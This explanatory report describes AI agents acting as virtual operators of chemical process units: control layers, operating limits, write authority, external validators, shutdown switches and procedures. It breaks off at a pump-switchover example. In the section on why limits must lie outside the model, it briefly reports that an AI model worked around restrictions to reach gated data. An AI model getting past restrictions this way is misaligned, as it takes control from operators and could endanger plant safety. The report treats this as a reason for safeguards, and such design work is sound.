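# AI Agents as Virtual Operators of Chemical Process Units: Operating Limits, Procedures and Safety Assurance

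## How a process unit is run and what a virtual operator does

A virtual operator is an AI agent that takes over some of the decisions a control-room operator makes for a process unit. A process unit is a group of equipment that does one step of production in a chemical plant or refinery, such as a reactor, or a distillation column with its heater and condenser. Automatic controllers already make most of the small adjustments, and people in a control room make the rest. How much a virtual operator can help or harm depends on the unit's physical behaviour and existing automation.

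### A distillation column

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. The mixture, or feed, enters a tall vessel partway up. A heat exchanger at the bottom, called the reboiler, boils part of the liquid, and the vapour rises through trays or packing while liquid flows down past it. The component with the lower boiling point (the light one) gathers at the top, where a condenser turns the vapour back into liquid. Some of this liquid returns to the column as reflux, and the rest leaves as the top product, or distillate. The heavy component leaves at the bottom.

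A control system can adjust only a few flows in a distillation column. *The dos and don'ts of distillation column control* (Skogestad, 2006) lists five manipulated variables when the feed rate is given: the flows of reflux, distillate and bottoms product, the boilup (the vapour coming off the reboiler) and the overhead vapour going into the condenser. Heating sets the boilup, and cooling sets the overhead vapour. The controlled variables, which have to stay at a target or inside a range, are the liquid levels in the condenser drum and the reboiler, the pressure, and a temperature at a chosen height in the column. Product purity matters most commercially, but composition measurements are delayed and less reliable, so Skogestad would usually keep them out of the fast loops and use temperature instead.

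A second reason to control a temperature is that the column drifts even when both levels and the pressure are held steady. Skogestad compares the column to a tank with light material in the upper part and heavy material in the lower. After a disturbance, the boundary between them slowly moves up or down, and without correction the heavy component eventually reaches the top product, or the light one reaches the bottom product. Only feedback (correction based on a measurement) stops the drift, and it has to act quickly because a disturbance soon changes the composition at the column's ends.

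Too much boilup also floods the column, because the rising vapour holds up the liquid until the trays fill and separation collapses. Too little cooling raises the pressure. A reboiler can run dry, and a drum can overfill. The column's limits therefore include a maximum impurity for each product and an allowed range for each flow and for the pressure.

Money pushes the column toward those limits. Skogestad writes the cost of running it as

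J = pF·F − pD·D − pB·B + pV·V

where F, D and B are the flows of feed, distillate and bottoms product, V is the boilup, and each p is a price, with pV covering both heating and cooling. Minimising J always puts the more valuable product exactly at its purity limit, since extra purity gives product away. If the methanol from a column may contain 2% water, the most profitable methanol contains 2% water. Where energy is very cheap, the best boilup is the largest the column can take before it floods. A profitable column thus runs close to some of its limits, and anyone adjusting it has little room for error.

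### The layers of control and protection

AIChE's *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016) describes a four-tier scheme with sensors and valves at the bottom. The next tier up is regulatory control, made up of fast automatic loops that each hold one variable at a target value, called its setpoint. Most of these loops use PID controllers, which position a valve based on the current gap between measurement and setpoint, the gap accumulated over time, and the rate at which the gap is changing. For most distillation columns, Skogestad recommends controlling pressure with cooling, drum level with distillate flow, reboiler level with bottoms flow, and temperature with boilup. King, in *Practical Process Control Part 10*, notes that reflux can also control the drum level and that reboiler heat can control the column level.

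Four control loops manipulate four of the column's five flows. The higher layers adjust the remaining flow, which is the reflux, as well as the setpoints of the four loops. The temperature setpoint affects product composition most, and the level setpoints have no effect on it once the column has settled. The regulatory layer carries out its instructions within seconds, according to *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023).

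Advanced control coordinates the loops, sometimes with simple logic. For example, a MIN-selector passes on the smaller of two controller outputs, so a controller guarding against flooding can cap the boilup set by the temperature controller. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) argues from two case studies that networks of such selectors can track changing limits without a dynamic model of the process. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model to predict the unit's behaviour over a future horizon. At each step, commonly every minute or so, it finds the moves that minimise a weighted sum of squared setpoint errors and squared input changes, subject to the constraints. It applies the first move, takes new measurements and solves the problem again. In some plants, an economic optimiser above the MPC recalculates the targets every few hours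 or days.

*Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) gives a rule of thumb that each control layer should respond 4 to 10 times more slowly than the one below it. The factor of 4 can be derived by assuming that the lower loop responds as a first-order system with time constant τ. At time t after a setpoint step, the loop has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ) of the distance to its new setpoint, which is 63% after one time constant and 98% after four. A supervisor that waits at least four time constants therefore acts on a loop that has practically settled. At a ratio of about 3 or less, the two layers begin to interact and resonate. The rule applies to an AI agent that moves setpoints just as it does to an MPC.

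*Supervisory control*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), places the operator at the same levels of the control hierarchy as the advanced controllers and the optimiser, as the alternative to them. The slides add that optimisers are rare, that MPC has spread less than people expected around 1990, and that manual control is still common. On many units, then, the supervisory layer is a person at a screen, working on a timescale of minutes to hours.

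The remaining layers act when control is failing. Suppose the cooling water to the condenser stops. Vapour no longer condenses, the pressure rises, and the pressure controller opens its cooling valve fully to no effect. At a set pressure, an alarm sounds. Designers set alarm limits inside the limits at which equipment stops, so that an operator has minutes to find the cause and cut the heat. If the pressure keeps rising and crosses a further limit, an interlock, which is fixed logic, closes the steam valve to the reboiler regardless of what anyone in the control room decides. Such a stop is called a trip.

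Ordinary interlocks may run in the distributed control system (DCS), the plant computer system that also runs the loops, alarms and operator screens. The safety instrumented system (SIS) has its own sensors, logic and valves, so it can bring the column to a safe state even when the DCS has failed. Both typically act in seconds, and much of that time is spent waiting for a valve to close. The last protection is the relief valve, typically a spring-loaded device that opens when the pressure overcomes the spring and vents vapour to a flare or other safe place. It needs no signal or power and opens almost at once.

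Higher control layers act more slowly and deliberately than lower ones, while protection layers get faster and simpler as the process gets closer to danger. An agent that takes minutes to decide can therefore do a supervisor's work but cannot replace a trip.

### What automation leaves to people

The operator covers the gaps between these layers. Some of this work is routine, such as changing the reflux or the temperature setpoint when the feed composition shifts or the afternoon gets hot, to stay on specification without wasting steam. At the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators had to position two valves on a butadiene column by hand until a reinforcement-learning controller took over, according to *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* in Chemical Processing.

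Changes of operating mode take more judgement. A fixed set of control loops suits one mode, and Skogestad's 2026 paper lists events that disrupt it: a new production bottleneck, a temporary stop for maintenance, batch operation, and some changes in feed or product rate. Each requires manual intervention, which he describes as a heavy burden on operators. Starting a column from cold is the extreme case, because levels, pressure and temperature all begin far from their setpoints, and someone has to establish them in the right order before the normal loops can take over.

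Operators follow standard operating procedures (SOPs), the plant's approved written steps for a task or condition. Cattarin (2026), in *Procedure management in refinery operations*, divides the situations these procedures cover into steady running, transitions between operating states, and abnormal or hazardous conditions. Axel Lorenz, head of process automation at Siemens, told Chemical Processing that operators still spend significant time watching different screens, acknowledging alarms, investigating causes, and identifying and carrying out the relevant SOP by hand.

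Upsets are the hardest part of an operator's job. Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, observes that control-room operators still handle most abnormal situations in continuous plants once a disturbance takes the process outside the assumptions of its automatic control. A plant may also have less working automation than its drawings show, because composition analysers are often out of service and advanced loops are often left in manual. When pressure rises, an operator has to decide whether it will correct itself and, if not, what caused it and whether to cut production or shut down. Either response loses production unnecessarily if the disturbance would have passed on its own.

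### From the first controllers to the virtual operator

Process control has been moving decisions from people to machines for a century. According to Skogestad, the first large continuous plants had one operator at each valve, which soon became impractical. A general-purpose PID controller reached the market in 1939, and MPC was common in refining and petrochemicals by the end of the 1980s. The virtual operator extends automation to decisions that had not been automated because nobody had managed to write them down as a control loop or an optimisation problem.

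An early virtual operator came from VTT, a Finnish research institute. *AI Operator*, a poster by Lappalainen, Linnosmaa and colleagues (2019) subtitled "A virtual guy for running an industrial process", describes an agent trained to start up a simulated water tank by adjusting a pump and four valves. Starting from shutdown, the agent had to bring the liquid level to 3 metres and the outflow to 40 kilograms a second. It could change the settings only at the beginning, after one minute and after two minutes.

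The method was Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Q-learning keeps a table with one entry, Q(s,a), for every pair of state s and action a. The entry estimates the total reward that will follow from taking that action in that state. In its standard form each step updates the entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ·max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

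Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the process has moved to, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state. α sets how far one trial shifts the estimate, and γ sets how much weight later rewards get. Several copies of the agent and the simulator updated one shared table. After 20,000 trials, which took about two and a half days on a single computer, the agent had learned what Lappalainen and colleagues call a good way to start up the process.

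The result is modest. Three decisions from one starting condition amount to a short start-up recipe, which is a much narrower task than keeping a unit steady through weeks of disturbances. The table also would not work for a column, where ten measurements split into ten bands each already make ten billion states. Later systems therefore replace the table with a function that generalises between states. The poster's second idea, which has had less attention, is to train such an agent while the plant is still being designed. If the agent cannot learn to run the design, the design may have a flaw, but a badly chosen reward or too few trials could also explain the failure.

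Products were appearing at about the same time. Neste (2019) announced a pilot of NAPCON Advisor, an application that suggests control actions to operators, in the same month as VTT's poster. OSIsoft describes a project for Shell's Scotford site in Canada that went further, in simulation. Its reinforcement-learning agent took over a glycol separation column after a loss of feed, held it at total reflux (all the condensed liquid returns to the column and no product is drawn), and restarted it when feed returned. On an operator training simulator, the agent did well in most cases, and in some it controlled the process more tightly than the operators in the comparison data. The cases in which it did not do well would determine whether it could be used on a real column.

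By June 2026, the idea had reached vendors' main control platforms. Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition as a system that acts on the operator's behalf to resolve anomalies, citing the retirement of experienced operators as one reason.

### Trained policies and language-model agents

The term "virtual operator" covers two technologies. One is a reinforcement-learning policy, like the one on VTT's tank, which maps measurements to control moves. It is trained for one unit and one reward. It can run as fast as the loops around it, so it can replace a PID or MPC controller, and its behaviour after training is repeatable enough to test in thousands of simulated runs. But it responds only to its inputs, so a change in the SOP does not affect its behaviour until an engineer changes the reward, the limits or the training.

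A language-model agent starts from a general model trained on text, and takes in plant data and documents as text. A rather promotional article in Hydrocarbon Engineering describes agents that combine sensor trends with manuals, standard operating procedures and piping diagrams to trace the cause of a problem. Alhazmi describes the mechanics more exactly for a simulated plant, where an alarm or a check every two hours triggers a decision. Software briefly summarizes the last four hours of measurements, the active alarms and the earlier actions, and the model returns one of twelve listed diagnoses and one action. The model had no training specific to the plant, and moving it to another process means regenerating the part of its instructions that describes the plant.

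A language model is more flexible than a trained policy, but it is also slower and less predictable. In Alhazmi's design, the regulatory loops run every 36 seconds, while the agent waits at least 15 minutes between decisions and cannot move a valve directly. Alhazmi also points out that a language model inside a fast feedback loop cannot be guaranteed to keep the process stable or within its constraints. For the column, then, a trained policy could plausibly set the boilup from minute to minute, while a language model is better suited to working out why the pressure is rising and which procedure applies.

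### Advice, approval and closed-loop action

Either kind of agent can have more or less power over the plant. An agent that only advises displays a recommendation, and the operator decides whether to make the change. COMPAS, which Evonik described in November 2026, works this way. Its developers simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained fast models on the results. The system now shows operators recommended settings for separating 1-butene, a hydrocarbon that is costly to isolate. One practitioner quoted in Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* had kept even an AI adviser from operations staff because it cost too much for the value it delivered.

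With action after approval, the agent prepares a specific change and the control system carries it out once a person confirms it. In closed-loop action, the agent's change goes to the control system without confirmation. ACHEMA's *From control loop to learning system*, a 2026 trend report from the process-industry trade fair, describes this shift as one from a human "in the loop" to a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and intervenes when it reaches its limits. Closed-loop action can be narrow. Alhazmi's agent could only move certain setpoints, switch on control loops that engineers had already built, start approved procedures or order a shutdown, and a separate program checked each proposal first. Product descriptions do not always distinguish these arrangements. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026),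 for example, mentions recommendations and automated decisions together.

The industry's usual scale comes from ARC Advisory Group, an industrial research firm. *Achieving Autonomous Operations*, by Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer, refines its upper levels for two associations of automation users, WIB and NAMUR, and is the source of the process-control examples in the last column.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
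|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | People make all decisions and do all the work | |
| 1, operations assistance | Systems supply information and people act on it | |
| 2, regulatory automation | Control loops hold setpoints | Operators monitor the process and step in when necessary |
| 3, advanced regulatory | Automation also handles abnormal conditions defined in advance | Feedforward control and MPC |
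| 4, select autonomy | The system acts alone in certain situations and informs people | Automation that recognises start-up, normal running and shutdown and responds to each |
| 5, full autonomy | The plant may need no human intervention | Automatic fallback when key instruments fail; loops that adapt themselves |

The scale measures how much people still have to do, but doesn't specify what technology does the rest. ARC's example of Level 4, switching from a failing pump to a standby, may not need AI, while a plant at Level 2 can use a language model for advice. Self-assessments also vary widely. ACHEMA reports that 400 energy and chemical executives surveyed for Schneider Electric rated their companies 3.52 on average, whereas most participants in a survey at NAMUR's November 2025 conference placed themselves at Level 2. The two groups were rating different companies, but a gap that large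 is still a good reason to ask which settings the software changes in any "autonomous" unit, and who has to agree first.

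## Operating limits and the agent's authority to change settings

An agent's write authority is the list of settings it may change, with the permitted range, step size and frequency of each change. Most of these values come from the plant's existing limits. Every important variable on a process unit has several nested limits, which together define the operating envelope, the set of conditions within which the unit may run. The limits serve different purposes, so an agent held to the wrong one can spoil product or shorten a vessel's life while staying within that limit.

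### How engineers derive the limits

Engineers start with the equipment's design limits and set the operating limits inside them. Designers calculate the highest pressure and temperature each vessel can take, and the lowest temperature at which its metal is still tough enough to hold pressure. SAFTENG's *Difference in PSI safe upper lower design limits and SOPs operating limits* treats these design values as the "safe upper and lower limits" that US rules require plants to document. The Louisiana Law Blog points out that where vessels are openly connected, the one with the lowest rating can set the limit for all of them.

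In an illustrative column with invented numbers, the design temperature is 180 °C. The target range is 148 to 152 °C, with an alarm at 155 °C, a safe operating limit at 160 °C and a trip at 165 °C. The trip point has to be low enough to allow for sensor error and further heating after the trip. If heat stored in the reboiler raises the temperature another 5 °C after the steam valve closes, and the sensor may read 2 °C low, the metal could reach 172 °C, which is 8 °C below the design temperature.

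The safe operating limit depends on both the equipment's design limits and the dynamics of the process, according to AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary*. Stauffer's *Don't Let Your Safe Operating Limits Leave You S.O.L. (Out of Luck)* describes it as the point where troubleshooting stops and predetermined actions bring the process to a safe state. On the illustrative column, an operator who sees 160 °C stops looking for the cause and cuts the steam. If the worst credible upset heats the column by 0.5 °C a minute, the operator has ten minutes to cut the steam in an orderly way before the trip shuts it off abruptly.

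Alarm limits come from alarm rationalisation, a review that the International Society of Automation sets out in its standard ISA-18.2. A team of engineers and operators goes through every existing or proposed alarm. It keeps only those that announce an abnormal condition to which an operator must, and can, respond in time. For each alarm that survives, Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation* has the team record the likely causes, the measurements that would confirm it, the corrective action and the time available. That time is the distance to the consequence divided by the speed of approach:

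t = (160 − 155) / 0.5 = 10 minutes

The operator must notice the alarm, check it against another instrument, act, and see the temperature start to fall within ten minutes. An upset of 2 °C a minute would leave only two and a half minutes. Rockwell Automation's example scheme rejects any alarm that combines a severe consequence with less than five minutes to respond, and the paper calls for an interlock wherever the operator would be too slow. Lowering the alarm to 153 °C would gain one more minute, but ordinary variation near the top of the target range would keep setting it off. Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization* describes the same trade-off and mentions faster instruments as another way to gain time.

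The target range is the innermost limit. AIChE's *Operating Limits* notes that these ranges usually protect product quality or efficiency but can also incorporate safety limits.

Plants often confuse these limits. Stauffer reports that exida, a safety consultancy, asked 150 functional-safety practitioners what information matters most in setting a safe operating limit. 51% chose either trip and relief-valve settings or normal operating limits over what the equipment can withstand. Deriving the safe limit from the trip point is circular, because the trip point should itself be based on what the equipment can withstand. Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common* adds that, after seven to nine rounds of compliance audits, some plants still document only one set of limits or point to their alarm and relief-valve settings instead. The article draws on two consultants'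 experience and gives no counts, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

The order of the limits also varies. In Chemical Processing's reactor example, safeguards act as the pressure approaches the safe limit, whereas the illustrative column's trip is set beyond its safe operating limit. Anyone configuring an agent has to establish what each setting is meant to protect before copying it. Many settings in the alarm table have nothing to do with safety, although the table is an especially tempting source to copy from.

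### Damage that depends on time

Some equipment damage depends on both how far a process variable goes out of range and how long it stays there. The American Petroleum Institute covers this in Recommended Practice 584, *Integrity Operating Windows* (second edition, 2021). An integrity operating window is a set of limits on the process variables that affect corrosion, cracking and other deterioration of equipment. Damage should be predictable inside the window, but Caserta (2020) warns in *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management* that predictable damage is not necessarily slow.

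Equipment typically deteriorates within hours to days beyond a critical limit and within weeks to months beyond a standard limit. Informational limits are for tracking longer trends. CEP (2020), AIChE's magazine, gives examples from crude oil distillation. Acidic water at the top of the column can corrode it rapidly, so acidity there has a critical limit. Extra sulfur in the feed speeds up corrosion above 260 °C but usually leaves time to plan a response, so sulfur content has a standard limit. *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment* (Hall, 2024) places the safe operating limit at the point where operators must act immediately and engineers should then assess whether the equipment is still fit for service.

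To set these windows, engineers identify the kinds of damage that a unit's fluids, temperatures and metals could produce, then rank each by the likelihood and consequence of failure. Davis's *Implementing an 'Integrity Operating Window' Program* describes a scheme in which high-risk damage gets a critical limit, medium-risk damage a standard limit and low-risk damage an informational limit.

A simple cap on temperature cannot enforce a standard limit. If running hot increases an agent's reward, the agent could hold the illustrative column at 152 °C for months, and the cap would allow every request. Enforcing a standard limit requires a running total, such as hours above 151 °C since the last inspection, and a rule for what happens when the allowance is used up. Some chemical measurements also arrive late. CEP describes samples that a laboratory normally tests once a week, and an agent could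 change a temperature dozens of times between results.

### From limits to write authority

The first limit on an agent's authority to change settings is a list of tags it may write to. A tag names one point in the control system, such as a controller's setpoint, and any tag not on the list is read-only. The list can be very short. PTQ (2025), a refining magazine, describes a reinforcement-learning controller at the Big West refinery for a debutaniser, a column that separates gasoline from lighter hydrocarbons. The controller mainly adjusted two variables, the reboiler duty and the temperature of the returning reflux, within user-defined constraints. The on-site copy was not connected to the cloud system used for training.

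Each tag needs an absolute clamp, a fixed minimum and maximum. For routine optimisation, the target range is the natural choice for the clamp, since the space between that range and the alarm exists to absorb disturbances. Operators can reasonably narrow the clamp during a shift, but widening it should require an engineer and the plant's formal change procedure. The agent should have no access to the clamp settings.

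A step limit caps the size of one move, and a rate limit caps the total movement over a longer period, so an agent cannot build a large change from many small ones. The minimum time between moves follows from Skogestad's rule that a supervisor should wait about four time constants for the loop below to settle. An action budget limits the number of requests in a shift. It should count rejected requests too, or an agent could keep trying variations until one was accepted. Once the budget runs out, the agent can still advise.

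The remaining provisions concern taking control away from the agent. With a communication timeout, the agent's software regularly sends the DCS a changing number, and the DCS disconnects the agent if the number stops changing. The number has to come from the program that makes the decisions, because if a network gateway generates it, it will keep changing after the agent freezes and the DCS will leave the agent connected.

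After a disconnection, the unit switches to its fallback, which is a predefined state or controller. Often the ordinary loop holds the last accepted setpoint. This works poorly if the agent stopped halfway through a linked change, such as after raising the feed but before raising the cooling, so linked changes need their own fallback. While the agent is off, its output tracks the actual setpoint, so that when it reconnects, its first move starts from the column's current setpoint without a jump.

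The operator must be able to turn the agent off without its cooperation and without giving a reason. Brian Ashcraft of Dow told Chemical Processing that an operator who cannot explain what a system is doing has to turn it off, because the operator's job is to keep the plant safe and running.

### Why the limits must lie outside the model

These limits must hold even when the agent is wrong, so something other than the agent must enforce them. A reinforcement-learning policy often learns a limit through a penalty in its reward, but a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty, and the learned behaviour may fail in conditions absent from training. A language model receives its limits as text, mixed with logs and documents that may contradict them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude worked around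 restrictions in some cases, for example to reach data that required a token or a fee, though the cases found had minimal real-world impact.

Three other systems should therefore enforce the limits. The DCS can handle the simple checks, such as clamps, step limits, the timeout and the off switch. A validator, which is software outside the AI model that accepts or rejects each proposed action, handles the checks that need a history or a process model. The SIS provides the trip, and the agent should not be able to write to the SIS. It is worth putting the clamp in both the validator and the DCS, so that a fault in one leaves the other working.

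An accident investigation shows why the trip needs its own hardware. *Overfill of vapour recovery units*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes a unit whose overfill protection, high-temperature protection and emergency shutdown all depended on its basic control system. When that system failed, it held the inlet and outlet valves open, and liquid ran through the unit and out of the air stack. Similarly, clamps in a DCS guard against a faulty agent, but they would not protect the unit if the DCS itself failed.

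### One request accepted and one rejected

Suppose the agent on the illustrative column may change only one tag, the temperature setpoint. The loop's time constant is 2.5 minutes, and the DCS ramps each accepted change at 0.2 °C a minute. The largest permitted step, 1 °C, takes five minutes to ramp and another ten minutes (four time constants) to settle, so changes must be at least 15 minutes apart.

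At 10:00 the bottom product contains slightly too much of the light component, and the agent requests a temperature increase from 150.0 to 150.8 °C. At 10:20 no new analysis has arrived, and it requests 153.5 °C. Its only earlier change in the past hour was 0.5 °C, at 09:35.

| Check (illustrative limits) | Request at 10:00: 150.8 °C | Request at 10:20: 153.5 °C | Where the check runs |
|---|---|---|---|
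| Agent switched on, loop in automatic, no alarm or trip | Pass | Pass | DCS |
| Agent's signal changed within the last 60 seconds | Pass | Pass | DCS |
| Tag on the permitted list | Pass | Pass | Validator and DCS |
| Data no more than 2 minutes old | 40 seconds: pass | 50 seconds: pass | Validator |
| Setpoint from 148 to 152 °C | Pass | Fail | Validator and DCS |
| Step of at most 1 °C | 0.8 °C: pass | 2.7 °C: fail | Validator and DCS |
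| At most 2 °C of movement in an hour | 1.3 °C: pass | 4.0 °C: fail | Validator |
| At least 15 minutes since the last move | 25 minutes: pass | 20 minutes: pass | Validator |
| At most 8 requests in a shift | Third: pass | Fourth: pass | Validator |
| Predicted peak below 153 °C | 151.4 °C: pass | 154.3 °C: fail | Validator |

The last row is a forward simulation check, in which the validator runs a process model to predict what the proposed action would do. After the 10:00 request passes, the DCS ramps the setpoint up over four minutes. The 10:20 request fails four checks, so the setpoint stays at 150.8 °C and the validator returns the reasons to the agent. The rejection goes into a log, but it should sound an alarm only if an operator has to act on it.

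The rejected temperature and its predicted peak were both below the alarm, the safe operating limit and the trip, so none of the column's existing protection would have reacted. If an engineer had set the clamp to the safe operating limit of 160 °C, the clamp would have allowed the rejected temperature.

The validator could have clipped the request to 152 °C instead of rejecting it. Conventional optimisers handle limits this way quite safely, because the limits are part of the calculation that produces the move. For a language-model agent, rejection is usually better. A request so far out of range suggests the agent has misread the situation, and carrying out part of a faulty plan may be worse than carrying out none. The agent can try again in smaller steps. A request for 151.8 °C would pass soon after 10:35, when the 09:35 move drops out of the hourly total, but no sequence of requests can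 take the setpoint past 152 °C.

If the temperature rises anyway, protection no longer depends on the validator. At 155 °C the alarm alerts the operator and suspends the agent's authority, at 160 °C the operator cuts the steam, and at 165 °C the safety instrumented system (SIS) closes the steam valve.

### Valves, setpoints, modes and procedures

It is safer to let an agent change a temperature setpoint than to let it move the steam valve directly. If the agent stops responding, the temperature control loop keeps correcting disturbances, and the clamp on the setpoint is in the same units as the limits table. Direct valve control has neither advantage. A valve fixed at 60% open supplies roughly the same heat whether the column needs it or not, and a clamp of 40 to 70% does not set a specific temperature limit. An agent that moves valves also has to be as fast and dependable as the loop it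 replaces, which for now rules out language models.

Changing a controller's mode can cause harm even though it is a single switch. For example, putting the pressure controller in manual turns off the correction that all the temperature limits depend on. Step and rate limits don't apply to a switch, so the validator needs a list of permitted mode changes and the conditions for each. Turning on a loop that engineers have already built and tested is much easier to justify than turning one off.

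A single command can start a whole procedure and may move dozens of valves. This can still be safer than letting an agent compose the moves itself, if engineers have approved and tested the sequence and fixed logic confirms that the unit is in the right state to begin. Alhazmi's agent on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant had a restricted menu of this kind. An agent that writes its own sequence has far wider authority, even if every step is on the permitted list.

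### Why a bounded setpoint does not bound the process

A setpoint is only a target, and the actual temperature can differ from it. If the steam valve sticks open, the column can reach 165 °C with a setpoint of 150 °C. If the sensor reads 3 °C low and the setpoint is 152 °C, the loop will hold the true temperature at 155 °C, and neither the alarm nor the validator will detect anything unusual.

Separate limits also allow dangerous combinations. Suppose, again for illustration, that a column floods when V + 0.5F exceeds 100, where V is the boilup and F the feed rate in suitable units. Operators normally run V between 40 and 70 and F between 60 and 100. Each maximum is acceptable separately, but together they give 120, well into flooding. Capping V at 50, the most the column can take at full feed, makes separate limits safe. But at the lowest feed the column could take 70, so the cap gives up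 20 units of boilup. That lost capacity matters on a column like Big West's debutaniser, which according to PTQ ran almost constantly near or beyond its flood point. Alternatively, a validator can check the combination itself, an idea that mathematical guarantees about process states take further.

An agent can also be wrong while every variable it measures is within limits. Dave Strobhar, a human-factors engineer, told Chemical Processing about an operator who faced a broken belt on a column's overhead air cooler. The operator recognised that the advanced controller would cut the feed as the temperature rose, adjusted the controller's model to hold the rate steady, and restored normal operation within 20 minutes. Another operator with an equipment failure on the same type of unit let the controller cut the feed and could not explain why it had done so. That cut was safe and within the controller's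 authority, but unnecessary.

### Limits that change with feed and operating mode

A fixed table of limits works only if a given reading always indicates the same condition. On a column, even a change in pressure alters what a temperature reading indicates, because a given mixture boils at a higher temperature when the pressure rises. With a slope of 20 °C per bar, an increase of 0.1 bar raises the boiling point by 2 °C, half the width of the illustrative target range. The column could then be at 150 °C and off specification. Engineers can correct the measured temperature for pressure before comparing it with the limits, but that correction does not account for a change in feed.

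Changes in feed affect the equipment as well as the product. CEP notes that many refinery units now process feeds that differ significantly from those they were designed for, including crudes with more sulfur and acid. Davis warns that extra sulfur can cause corrosion in places the integrity engineers did not anticipate, and that they may never be told about the change. An agent might reasonably find a cheaper way to run the new feed while still using limits calculated for the old one. Chemical Processing's *Heed the Warning* adds that safe operating limits change continually in some processes, and that different groups in a plant may keep conflicting limits for the same measurement in different software.

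Each operating mode needs its own table of limits. Emerson's *Alarm Rationalization* (2019) gives the example of a steam generator that the plant can bypass while the surrounding equipment keeps running. A low liquid level is a high-priority alarm when the generator is in use and meaningless when it is bypassed, but the high-level and high-pressure alarms remain active in both states. Fixed logic determines the state from the flows of the hot stream, feedwater and steam. If at least two exceed their thresholds, the logic treats the generator as in use, so one bad flow meter cannot change the result.

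The same logic could select an agent's write authority. During start-up, the illustrative column is far below 148 °C and its usual clamp is useless, so the agent would have to use a different table or have no write authority. The logic that identifies the state must also be outside the agent, or the agent could obtain wider limits by declaring a different mode. When the measurements match no known state, the safe choice is to suspend the agent's write access and leave control to the unit's ordinary loops and the operator.

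Mode-dependent limits take a lot of work to maintain. Chemical Processing's audit article says a large process may already need hundreds of documented limits, and each additional mode means reviewing many of them again. A plant may reasonably give an agent authority in one well-understood mode and keep people in charge in the others.

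## Operating procedures as instructions for an agent

Write authority limits how far an agent can move a setting, but it does not determine which setting the agent should move or when. On most units, that information is in the standard operating procedures, which engineers wrote for trained people. Before an agent can use these procedures, somebody has to add the details that a trained reader would fill in from experience.

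### What a procedure contains

eCFR's *Operating procedures*, a section of the US federal rules on preventing chemical accidents, requires written steps for each phase of operation, from initial start-up to emergency shutdown. It also requires operating limits, the consequences of crossing them, and the steps that correct or avoid a deviation. British guidance covers the layout. HSE's *Operating procedures* puts the prerequisites at the start, so that the operator can check it is safe to proceed, and each warning directly before the step it concerns. HSE's *Revitalising procedures* asks for one action per step and numerical limits. Some procedures also have hold points, where work pauses until someone has checked a result. CPUC, California's utility regulator, wants power-plant procedures to mark these clearly, along with any check that a second person must make independently.

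*Revitalising procedures* recommends full step-by-step instructions if a task is safety-critical, highly complex or rare, or if the user is inexperienced. Otherwise a checklist or diagram may be enough. An experienced operator knows which valves "line up pump B" refers to, what the pump should sound like, and when to give up and try something else. An agent is better treated as an inexperienced user, so the short checklists that work well for experienced operators are the hardest procedures for it to follow.

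### Text, graphs and executable procedures

The simplest approach is to give a language model the text of the procedures. Software splits the plant's documents into passages, searches for those closest in meaning to the current situation, and adds them to the model's input. The procedures don't need to be rewritten, and a revision takes effect as soon as it enters the index. But the search may return a step without its precondition from an earlier page, or the procedure for a similar pump on another unit. Even when the search returns the right text, nothing guarantees that the model will follow it.

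A graph stores the same knowledge as items and links. The items can be pumps, valves, interlocks and procedure steps, with links such as "feeds" or "must be open before". Much of it can come from the piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID), the drawing that shows a unit's pipes, valves and instruments. *Talking like Piping and Instrumentation Diagrams (P&IDs)* (2025) converts machine-readable diagrams into a graph that a language model can query. *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (2026) tests a similar system with questions such as which valves would isolate a tank from all upstream equipment. Ordinary software can answer that question exactly by following each pipe upstream to the first valve. The language model is less dependable, and the 2025 paper reports that inaccurate and invented answers remain significant problems. The diagram also lacks the procedure steps and each valve's current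 position, so somebody has to add them.

With executable procedures, the agent only chooses which of the control system's tested sequences to start, as Alhazmi's agent could. It can still pick the wrong procedure or start one at the wrong time, but it cannot skip a step. The disadvantage is the engineering work, since the agent cannot respond to an upset unless someone has built a procedure for it. The three approaches also work well together: text helps the model interpret the situation, a graph lets a validator check the model's proposal, and an executable procedure carries it out.

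### ISA-106 and state-based control

Plants were automating procedures well before language models existed. The current standard, ANSI/ISA-106.00.01 from ISA (2023), covers start-up, shutdown, abnormal situations and changes of feed or product in continuous processes. It excludes batch processes and procedures that run inside a safety instrumented system.

The standard defines two styles of control. Sequence-based control translates an SOP directly into a series of commands. State-based control treats the equipment as always being in exactly one defined state, such as stopped, starting or running. Morgan explains in *Automating procedures in the continuous process* that the program changes state only when the conditions for that transition hold. A fault sends it to a fault state, where it waits for a recovery command. State-based control suits an agent better because each state can have its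 own list of permitted requests and its own alarm limits. A plain sequence specifies only the next step, which may be wrong if the plant has changed since the previous step.

ISA-106 also separates the physical equipment, the requirements of a procedure and the program that implements them. Engineers can therefore test the program against a requirement such as "reflux continues throughout the switchover", whether a person or an agent gives the start command. Each implementation includes that command, the steps, and the criteria for success or failure.

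A plant can document an instruction such as "check that the pump sounds normal" but may have no instrument to carry it out. Morgan's argument that a plant can automate any procedure it can document is therefore too optimistic for such instructions. Another ISA article makes a narrower case for automating well-defined, deterministic functions so that operators can concentrate on exceptions.

### A pump switchover

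Swapping one pump for its spare is among the uses of procedure automation that ISA (2018) lists. Suppose the illustrative column has two reflux pumps, A running and B on standby, with remotely operated discharge valves. A short procedure, again with invented numbers, might read:

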